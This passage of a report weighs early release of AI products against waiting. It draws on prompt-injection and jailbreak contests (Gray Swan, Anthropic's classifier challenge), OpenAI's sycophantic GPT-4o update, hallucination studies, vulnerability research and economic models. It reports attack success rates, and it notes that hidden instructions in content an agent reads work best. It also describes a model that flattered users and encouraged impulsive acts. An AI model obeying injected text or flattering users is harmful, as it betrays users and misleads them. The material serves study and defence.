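
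## What other cases show about outside testing and wide use

Irarrázaval's email test showed that outsiders can attack an agent that nobody relies on. Larger contests of the same kind better show how much a developer can learn before launch.

### Contests to attack AI agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by getting an assistant to show them another patient's medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings, without knowing which model they faced. The agents used imitation tools, so successful attacks exposed no real patient's records.

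Entrants in the competition successfully attacked all 22 models. On average, they succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material that the agent read, compared with 5.7% when they typed the attack into the chat. Several of the models were not yet on the market, so outsiders could find these faults without a public launch.

The entrants' attacks gave researchers a harder test, though the entrants did not supply fixes. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so waiting for general progress in AI may not make a developer's agent safer.

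A later Gray Swan contest, the one in which attacks worked far more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on Claude Opus 4.5, dealt only with prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 entrants attacked 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Entrants could see the conversation in which they were planting their text and knew exactly what the agent had to do for the attack to count. Real attackers rarely know this much, so a similar attacker making a single attempt in ordinary use would probably succeed less often than the entrants did.

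The results suggest that a few skilled people matter more than a large crowd. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three settings each. In each of four groups, one person had written every attack. One of those people had a template that worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. An open contest may still be a good way to find such people, since nobody can be sure in advance who they are.

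Successes against each model also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the contest. Slight variations on one attack counted separately, so the entrants may not have kept finding new weaknesses, but they showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

When the organisers tried attacks that had beaten one model on the others, the success rate depended on which model the attacks had first worked on. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. This is a problem for iterative deployment, because the attacks a developer collects by releasing a weak agent may be of little use in predicting what will defeat a stronger successor.

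Afterwards, the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the complete set to government institutes in the UK and the US. When they retested Google's models, the selected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have learned from contests like this one, but the improvement could equally have come from its other research. The companies still had to develop fixes themselves, though Dziemian and colleagues recommended defences outside the model that limit what an agent can do and stop untrusted text from deciding its next step.

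Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. In November, Reflection said its Beam model was taking part in a newer three-week contest, with large prizes for prompt injections against production agents. Entrants attack a model together with the software a company puts around it for customers, so the contest can test permissions and filters as well as the model. Reflection, a co-sponsor, called the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind. It was still under way, so it could not yet show whether agents in real products resist attacks better than models in simulated settings.

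### Anthropic's public test of its classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype. According to Willison (2025), it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found one. Willison was disappointed by this standard, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have been worrying.

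The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic developed a version that refused only 0.38% more of them than an unprotected model did. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration with eight forbidden questions in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the safeguard held for five days. By the end, 339 people had made more than 300,000 attempts. Four had got through all eight questions, and one had found a universal jailbreak.

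The public therefore found in a week what a smaller invited group had missed in two months. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups faced different questions and probably different versions of the safeguard, but it is still evidence against relying only on invited testers. It does not show that Anthropic needed to release a product, since the public tested a temporary demonstration that nobody used for real work. Anthropic then had about three months to apply what it learned from the public test before it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind in May 2025.

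### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who design a contest have to decide what counts as a failure, so they can overlook faults they didn't think to test for. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

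OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the fault clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Chief executive Sam Altman said that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying customers would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasted a few days could affect many people.

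Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company released the update because of these results and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers' judgement.

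Supporters of release can point out that the public exposed a fault in three days that OpenAI's tests had missed, and that the company could reverse the update for everyone within about a day of starting to roll it back. Supporters of withholding can reply that the testers had noticed something before the public did, and that holding the update back for another week would have harmed users very little, since they already had a working version of GPT-4o.

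The case supports limited release less well, because OpenAI tried the update on a small group first and the results were misleading. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have failed too, because it would have measured which replies people preferred and how much they used the product, and people often like flattery. Interviewing users about their conversations might have worked better. OpenAI later said it might add a phase in which volunteers try some models and comment on them before launch.

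User feedback also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Public complaints, however, helped OpenAI notice the problem, so a developer that wants to learn from wide use has to decide which kinds of feedback to trust.

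Results are unlikely to come as quickly with prompt injection. Users could see the flattery, but a successful injection may leave no trace. OpenAI could also return to an older model without the new fault. This mattered because, as former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggested, a company cannot simply switch off sycophancy once it is trained into a model's weights. No older version of a broadly useful agent is immune to prompt injection, so a developer that withdrew such an agent would have no safe replacement.

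OpenAI responded mainly by changing its pre-launch process. It began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when other measures looked good. It had previously used its hallucination tests more to track general progress than to decide whether a model was ready.

### Hallucination after four years of public chatbots

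Researchers were already classifying hallucinations in 2020, so they didn't need a public chatbot to discover the problem. Hundreds of millions of people have encountered hallucinations since OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, so hallucination is a good test of whether long public exposure helps to solve an open problem.

The results of outside testing depend on the task. The company Vectara checks whether models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document, and researchers have repeated this test across several generations of models. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives the results for OpenAI's models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) reused programming questions from a study of 2024 models by Spracklen and colleagues, and counted how often newer models named a package (ready-made software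 that programmers can install) that did not exist.

Other tests use factual questions that the model can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses questions beyond a model's knowledge and measures what share of its failures are wrong answers rather than refusals.

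| What the test measures | Earlier models | Later models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in summaries | GPT-4: 1.8% | GPT-5: 1.4% | TechRadar |
| Invented names among all packages mentioned | 2024 commercial models: 5.2% on average | Five models of 2025 and 2026: 3.6% to 5.0% | Churilov |
| Wrong answers to short factual questions | o4-mini: 75% | GPT-5-thinking-mini: 26% | OpenAI |
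| Wrong answers as a share of failures on obscure questions | GPT-4.1: 98% to 99% | GPT-5 nano and mini: 3% to 4% | *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* |

The large improvements came in the tests where a model can say that it does not know. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini (22% against 24%), but it declined to answer 52% of the time, compared with 1% for the older model. Its developers had made it much less likely to guess, without teaching it more facts. Declining to answer is less help when someone asks for a working program or a summary, because the job is still not done.

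The progress on package names may be even smaller than it looks. When Churilov checked his results against the live registries from which programmers download packages, and corrected some counting errors, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The 2024 figures were not corrected in the same way, so the true rates for those models may also have been lower. Open-weight models did improve, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in Churilov's study. He ran the models in April 2026, and newer ones might do better.

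Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer correctly. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. A model with a 4% rate that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would give wrong answers to one or two of the other 40. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly. These scores are not comparable with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis removed some easy questions in October. They suggest that a developer can now build a model that rarely states a false fact when asked a direct question.

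### Why models hallucinate, and where the progress came from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation in two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. A model that often fails at the easier task will also produce errors when it writes. They prove that

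err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements one would missort by using the model's probabilities to separate valid statements from random errors in an even mix of the two. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For a fact such as a birthday, there are hundreds of wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small. δ is also usually small after pretraining. A model whose probabilities would missort 10% of such statements should therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

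Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. This does not prove that hallucination is inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be useless.

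The second part of the explanation concerns later training, when developers try to improve a model's scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so training for a high score encourages guessing. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and guessing would raise the score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the most popular tests to stop penalising uncertainty. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would change much while the main ones reward guessing. Artificial Analysis already scores models in the way they favour, deducting points for wrong answers but not for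 declining to answer.

This research, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, required mathematics and existing tests but no records of how the public uses chatbots. The remedy is also up to those who train and test the models. On this evidence, laboratory research explains the problem better than wide use does, and developers could have trained their models to admit ignorance without a public launch.

Users have contributed test material. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. These figures may exaggerate the progress. If people flagged the prompts because an older model had answered them badly, a different model would probably do better on them even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere.

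An earlier OpenAI release allows a rough comparison between users' reports and the company's own test. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* describes two evaluations of that model with web search. Hallucinations fell by 26.8% on questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and by 22.5% in the evaluation that drew on user feedback. The two evaluations showed similar progress, though the users' reports may have drawn attention to different mistakes.

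None of these results separates the effect of wide use from the effect of research. Wide use may also have helped indirectly, since customers pay for research and a chatbot's public mistakes embarrass its developer. A developer could measure how much user reports contribute by training two copies of a model, one with the reports and one without, and comparing them on questions drawn from neither the reports nor its own research.

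### Open-source software and "many eyes"

Much of the hope that outsiders will fix AI products comes from open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people examine a program, the fix for any bug will be obvious to someone.

Studies of how long vulnerabilities survive support a weaker claim. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined 15 versions of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its security, over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these older vulnerabilities became less frequent, which suggests that fewer were left to find. But people found them slowly: their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

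*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated the lifetimes of vulnerabilities in several large open-source projects. The average was more than four years, but ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, which protects connections to a large share of websites. Both have very many users, so wide use alone cannot explain the difference. Google employs engineers to work on Chromium and pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, while OpenSSL depended for many years on a very small team. The study did not test whether this caused the difference. Neither study compared open-source programs with similar closed ones, so they do not show how much publishing the code helped.

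Researchers have also studied whether publishing a vulnerability makes the developer fix it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the vulnerability was public. For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing the patch each day, that would shorten the average wait from 100 days to about 40. People did not disclose vulnerabilities at random, so some of the difference could reflect the kinds they disclose early.

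Disclosure can also help attackers. In an earlier study of attack data, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks rose sharply when a vendor patched a previously secret vulnerability. Attackers can learn from a patch where the fault was, and many users are slow to install patches.

An accident allowed Churilov to test whether publicizing an AI fault helps attackers. If a model keeps recommending a package that does not exist, a criminal can register the name, upload malicious software and wait for programmers to install it. Churilov's list of such invented names was publicly visible for six months before he noticed. In that time, someone registered a real package under about 1% of the names, the same rate as for names that had never been public. His data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, so publication gave attackers little or no help.

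Publishing research on the fault does not seem to have led to a fix either. Spracklen and colleagues had already described it and released their data, yet the newer models invented package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024. The registries did more to limit the harm, by removing malicious software uploaded under at least 23 of the invented names. This was an ordinary repair to the system around the model, like most of the repairs volunteers made to OpenClaw.

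The software studies are a weak guide to open problems because they concern faults that programmers know how to fix. Disclosure makes a vendor act sooner by putting its reputation and customers at risk. The same pressure can make an AI company add a permission check or block a known attack, but it cannot make the company release a complete fix that nobody has invented. The supply of old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD could shrink because a repaired line of code stays repaired unless someone changes it, whereas an attacker can reword a blocked prompt injection and try again. Publicity could still help by drawing more researchers to the problem, as Steinberger hoped, but Arora and his colleagues measured how quickly vendors released patches, which is little evidence of how quickly researchers make discoveries.

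## How to weigh the cost of waiting against the harm of early release

Even if releasing a product would bring a solution sooner, the product might do too much harm in the meantime to justify release. The developer has to compare what people lose by waiting with what they suffer while the fault remains. The simple model below illustrates this comparison. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. Economists and computer scientists have published more elaborate models, which disagree mainly about how people learn.

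### A simple model

Suppose a product brings benefits worth v a year and, until someone solves its open problem, does harm worth h a year. The discount rate, r, is the proportion by which a benefit loses value for each year people wait for it. The yearly rate at which people solve the problem is s0 if the developer withholds the product and s1 if the developer releases it. At a rate of 0.20, a solution takes five years on average (1 divided by 0.20), though it could come much sooner or later.

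Without the fault, the product would be worth v/r today. At a discount rate of 5%, for example, a benefit of 100 a year for ever is worth 100/0.05 = 2,000. Withholding postpones the whole benefit until the solution arrives, which on average reduces its value today to a fraction s0/(r + s0):

withholding = (v/r) × s0/(r + s0)

Release brings the benefit at once, but people also suffer the harm until someone solves the problem. Harm of h a year that ends at rate s1 costs h/(r + s1) today:

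release = v/r − h/(r + s1)

Both courses fall short of the v/r that a faultless product would be worth. Withholding falls short by v/(r + s0) and release by h/(r + s1). Release is therefore better when h/(r + s1) is less than v/(r + s0), or

h/v < (r + s1)/(r + s0)

If release does not speed up the solution, the right-hand side is 1, and the developer should release the product only if it does more good than harm each year. A product that does more harm than good at first can still be worth releasing if release speeds up the solution.

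If v = 100, h = 150, r = 0.05, s0 = 0.20 and s1 = 0.45, the harm is 1.5 times the benefit. This is below the limit of 0.50/0.25 = 2, so release is better. The table compares this case with some others.

| Course | Yearly rate of solution | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.20 | 1,600 |
| Release, and the solution comes sooner | 0.45 | 1,700 |
| Release, but the solution comes no sooner | 0.20 | 1,400 |
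| Release with a faster solution, but a 1% yearly chance of losing 10,000 | 0.45 | 1,500 |
| Limited release to 5% of users | 0.40 | 1,772 |

A 1% yearly chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 100 a year. Adding it raises the harm, h, from 150 to 250, which is 2.5 times the benefit, so withholding is better. The risk of a rare disaster can therefore make withholding the better choice even if the developer never sees one in testing.

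The limited release does best because it exposes few people and the developer still learns a lot from it. Each year, people miss 95% of the benefit (95) and suffer 5% of the harm (7.5), a total of 102.5. Dividing this by 0.45 gives a shortfall of about 228, compared with 300 for full release and 400 for withholding. The limited release would still be slightly better than withholding even if it raised the solution rate only from 0.20 to 0.21. It would have to raise the rate to about 0.29 to be better than full release.

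Uncertainty about s1 makes release less attractive. Suppose the developer thinks s1 is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.20. The average is still 0.45, but release is worth 1,800 in the first case and 1,400 in the second. That averages 1,600, which is no better than withholding. If the developer could quickly tell which rate was correct and withdraw the product when it was the low one, the average value of release would return to almost 1,700. A company that can switch its product off therefore has a stronger case for trying a release than Steinberger had with OpenClaw.

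If nobody ever solves the problem, both rates are zero. Withholding is then worth nothing, and release is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the harm. This may apply to prompt injection, if OpenAI is right that nobody is likely to solve it fully. The developer would then do better to reduce h than to wait for a complete fix.

### What the simple model leaves out

The model adds everyone's gains and losses together, so its result is the same whether the harm falls on willing users or on strangers. It also omits competition.

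This calculation treats a disaster as a large one-time loss, after which everything continues as before. If a disaster ended the product for good, besides causing the loss of 10,000, release would be worth about 1,471 instead of 1,500. The difference is small because there is only about a 2% chance of a disaster before the problem is solved. If a disaster ended far more than one product, no one could be confident what number should replace 10,000.

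The calculation also omits partial fixes, which account for most of the progress on AI agents. If better permissions and filters cut the harm from 150 to 90 a year, release would be worth 1,640 even if it did not speed up a complete solution. A developer could add such protections before launch, so partial fixes strengthen the case for both a short delay and eventual release.

Finally, release could slow the solution. OpenClaw's maintainers spent much of their time reading reports, and a company's engineers may spend theirs on urgent patches instead of research. If s1 were 0.15, below the 0.20 for withholding, the limit would fall to 0.8, and the developer should withhold even some products that do more good than harm.

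### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that might be dangerous. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new one will turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old one. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they should think one is.

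A sector should adopt the new technology when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the danger would become apparent, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. L is the loss from being unable to switch back, counted over all future years. In the example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so this year's gain must exceed 0.5% of L. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8% and the threshold falls to about 0.2% of L.

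Sectors where a new technology could do little damage should adopt it first, and the others should follow as the evidence improves. In one example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, provided that the potential damages are large. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total. Where damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

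The example rests partly on guesses. Its growth figures are based on a published forecast, and its 20% is double a survey's median estimate of existential risk. But it simply assumes that damages range from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors would be stuck. The 40 and 60 years follow from these numbers and should not be treated as a timetable for releasing AI products.

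Private firms in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only some of the damage. One remedy is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it blocked its browser agent from financial websites.

### Learning by use

In the main version of Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more and could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes people more likely to discover the harm.

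Suppose AI would bring a benefit of 100 in each period, but there is a 75% chance that it would also do damage of 150. Adopting it everywhere in the first period would lose 12.5 on average. But if it turns out to be harmless, people can keep it for the second period and gain another 100. The 25% chance of that gain is worth about 24 today if the second period counts for 95% as much as the first. Adoption is worth about 11 overall, so people should adopt AI even though they expect to lose at first.

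In general, if people can reverse adoption, they should adopt fully when

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

where μ is the probability of harm, b the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight given to the second period. The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own calculation of the expected payoff requires a plus. With the numbers above, the limit is about 80%. If people could learn nothing from use, it would be 67%.

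If people cannot reverse adoption, they should adopt fully at once only when the chance of harm is below about 51%. Above that, a planner who still expects more good than harm should begin with partial adoption and wait for the results. A planner who expects slightly more harm than good may also want some early use, because it could reveal that the technology is safe. Gans therefore favours haste only in some cases, and his argument for it is strongest when use is the only way to learn and the developer can withdraw the product.

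He calls the alternative "lab learning" and thinks it works best when the laboratory resembles real use. Laboratory tests of prompt injection resemble real use fairly well, since contestants found thousands of successful attacks on agents with imitation tools. Laboratory tests are less likely to show how people will behave after using an agent for a year, such as whether they stop checking its work.

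Both models are about discovering whether a technology is harmful, but a developer with an unsolved problem already knows about the fault. Wide use could show how much harm the fault does without bringing anyone closer to a fix.

### When a pilot is worth its cost

A business that might buy an AI system faces a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying a system now, running a pilot and waiting. A pilot earns the business nothing directly, but it teaches staff how to use the system. It is better than waiting when the expected value of what they learn exceeds the pilot's cost. For example, a pilot might cost 10 and make a later system worth 30 more, with a 50% chance that the business will buy one. Ignoring the delay, what staff learn is worth 15 on average, so the pilot is worthwhile.

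Fast progress can make full deployment less attractive, because a business that builds its work around today's model may be unable to use all the improvements in the next one. Waiting would let it start with the better model. Fast progress can also make a pilot more valuable if the staff can apply what they learned to the new system, though a month spent learning one product's menus may be of little use a year later.

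Tewari, a venture investor, did not estimate these quantities from data on real firms. The model also includes only the firm's own profit, so a pilot could satisfy the condition and still be harmful if an agent sent out a customer's private information.

### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a laboratory whose new AI model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, a capability that both attackers and defenders can use. The laboratory can release the model to everyone, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides. Attackers have to find a vulnerability and write a program that exploits it, while defenders have to find the vulnerability, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

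The success rates used by Landolt and colleagues show why a head start for defenders could matter. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker takes about seven weeks on average to prepare an attack on a new vulnerability, while a defender takes about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, preparing the attack takes almost twelve weeks, so on average the patch comes first. Users then take another nine weeks to install it everywhere.

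In this calculation, defenders gain little when they and attackers get better models at the same time. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' losses hardly change. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two vulnerabilities to fix, the best policy is to give defenders the new model 24 weeks before everyone else, which reduces attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

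A language model, GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from test results and other documents while playing five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Landolt and colleagues also had to assume a cost for delaying release, which they set at 5% of the weekly damage from an unpatched vulnerability. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of their simulations. But the simulations varied the rates only by as much as the five experts disagreed, so they would not reveal an error that all five shared.

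They also assume that attackers cannot get the new model, or one equally good, before the public does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops this assumption. It considers a laboratory deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, when both attackers and defenders may find a substitute while the weights are withheld. Well-funded attackers might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have no such option. If attackers find substitutes faster, withholding gives them an advantage over defenders.

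Commey supposes that attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one. If the model were equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would help a larger share of defenders than of attackers. But release would also help opportunists who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, and they could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

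Defenders benefit from a head start only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is now the yearly rate at which defenders finish their work, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's main example, a head start of 1.72 years succeeds about 72% of the time. If defenders took two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year head start would succeed 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would not do much better. Anthropic's Project Glasswing suggests that defenders' work can be slow, since its public register listed few fixes for the vulnerabilities found in open-source software.

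Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for all the assumptions by judgement. Depending on how wide those ranges were, controlled access was best in 7.7% to 32.3% of combinations.

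These two models apply only partly to unreliable products. An attacker needs victims who use a faulty email agent more than a copy of the agent. The closest equivalent of a head start would be to let security researchers attack the agent before real users get it.

### Whether researchers can use the extra time

Waiting does little good if researchers make no progress in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks when a regulator could promise both to delay AI development by no more than a year and to keep the monthly risk of irreversibly losing human control over AI below a limit. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is a different person from Gans.

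In Gan's example, the final and most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 more, for a total of 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the example assumes.

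This is a minimum, because a developer that devoted all its resources to safety would never build the final model. Gan proposes that the developer do only safety research for the first year, then follow its original development plan a year late. The available computing power quadruples in that year, so development that would have taken half of it then takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety.

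This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original example. Customers receive no service during the 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. This loss is fairly small because computing power and model quality keep growing, which makes the later years much more valuable.

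No one has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. Gan took the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a productivity value that would make a year's pause reduce the risk to 40%, which is also the group's judgement. Claude helped derive the algebra and write the simulation, and Gan checked the results. The example shows how much the case for waiting depends on the unknown productivity of safety research, since a year's delay achieves less when that productivity is lower.

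Suppose attacks on a developer's AI agent succeed 8% of the time and the developer wants to reduce this to 0.5%, which requires four halvings. If each halving has recently taken six months, the developer should expect to wait about two years. If the success rate has not fallen for a year, the developer has little reason to think another year of the same research will help.

### When the old product also does harm

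Withholding a product prevents the harm it would cause, but sometimes people go on using something worse. Kalra and Groves examined such a case in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND. They compared allowing driverless cars on US roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report on self-driving cars, compares earlier and later release across hundreds of scenarios, with different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. In the short term, releasing the cars earlier saved lives in nearly all scenarios. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

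In the simple model, h should be the harm done by the new product minus the harm done by whatever it replaces. Human drivers kill many people, so h is negative for a self-driving car that is 10% safer. Releasing the car is then better than waiting, even if release doesn't speed up further improvement.

Releasing a product early can save lives at first and still be a mistake if it slows improvement down. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, and cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Replacing every driver now with a car that is 10% safer would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over the ten years. But if early crashes turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars by two years, an extra 800 people would die in each of those years, or 1,600 in total. The early release would then cause 600 more deaths than it prevented.

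The comparison with driverless cars supports releasing AI agents early only if they replace something at least as risky. Human assistants also misread instructions and fall for fraudulent emails. If an agent made fewer such mistakes than the person who would otherwise do the work, withholding it could increase the harm. But many people who install an agent had no assistant before. For them, most of the harm from prompt injection is new, because nobody was previously reading hidden text in their email and acting on it.

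### What would have to be measured

It is hardest to measure how fast problems would be solved with release and without it, because a developer can observe only one of these outcomes for a given product. Researchers could instead compare similar products in full release, limited release and private testing, and record how long it takes in each case to halve the success rate of a fixed group of skilled attackers. They would have to keep hiring attackers who adapt to the fixes.

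The benefit is easier to measure. A company with a waiting list could choose at random who gets the product first, then compare how much work that group and the people still waiting get done. It should subtract the time the first group spends supervising the agent and correcting its mistakes.

To estimate the harm, researchers need to count losses among both users and the people whose information the product handles. Users' reports alone could miss many prompt injections. Researchers could place decoy passwords in volunteers' accounts and record how often someone tries to use them. They would also need to know how often similar thefts happen to people who don't use an agent.

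Large disasters are too rare for developers to estimate their probability by counting them. Developers could record near misses, such as an agent trying to make an unauthorised payment but being blocked by a spending limit, though they would still need judgement to estimate the probability of disaster from these records. A company could test reversibility more directly by withdrawing a feature from some users for a week and seeing whether they can return to their old way of working.

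The value of giving defenders early access depends mainly on how soon they install their fixes and how soon attackers find a substitute for the withheld product. Organisations can record when they install fixes, but attackers have strong reason to hide when they find a substitute.

In the simple example, raising the discount rate from 1% to 10% lowers the limit on h/v from 2.19 to 1.83, but release is better at both rates. People who value the future differently could therefore still agree on this decision, but a different estimate of s1 could easily reverse it.

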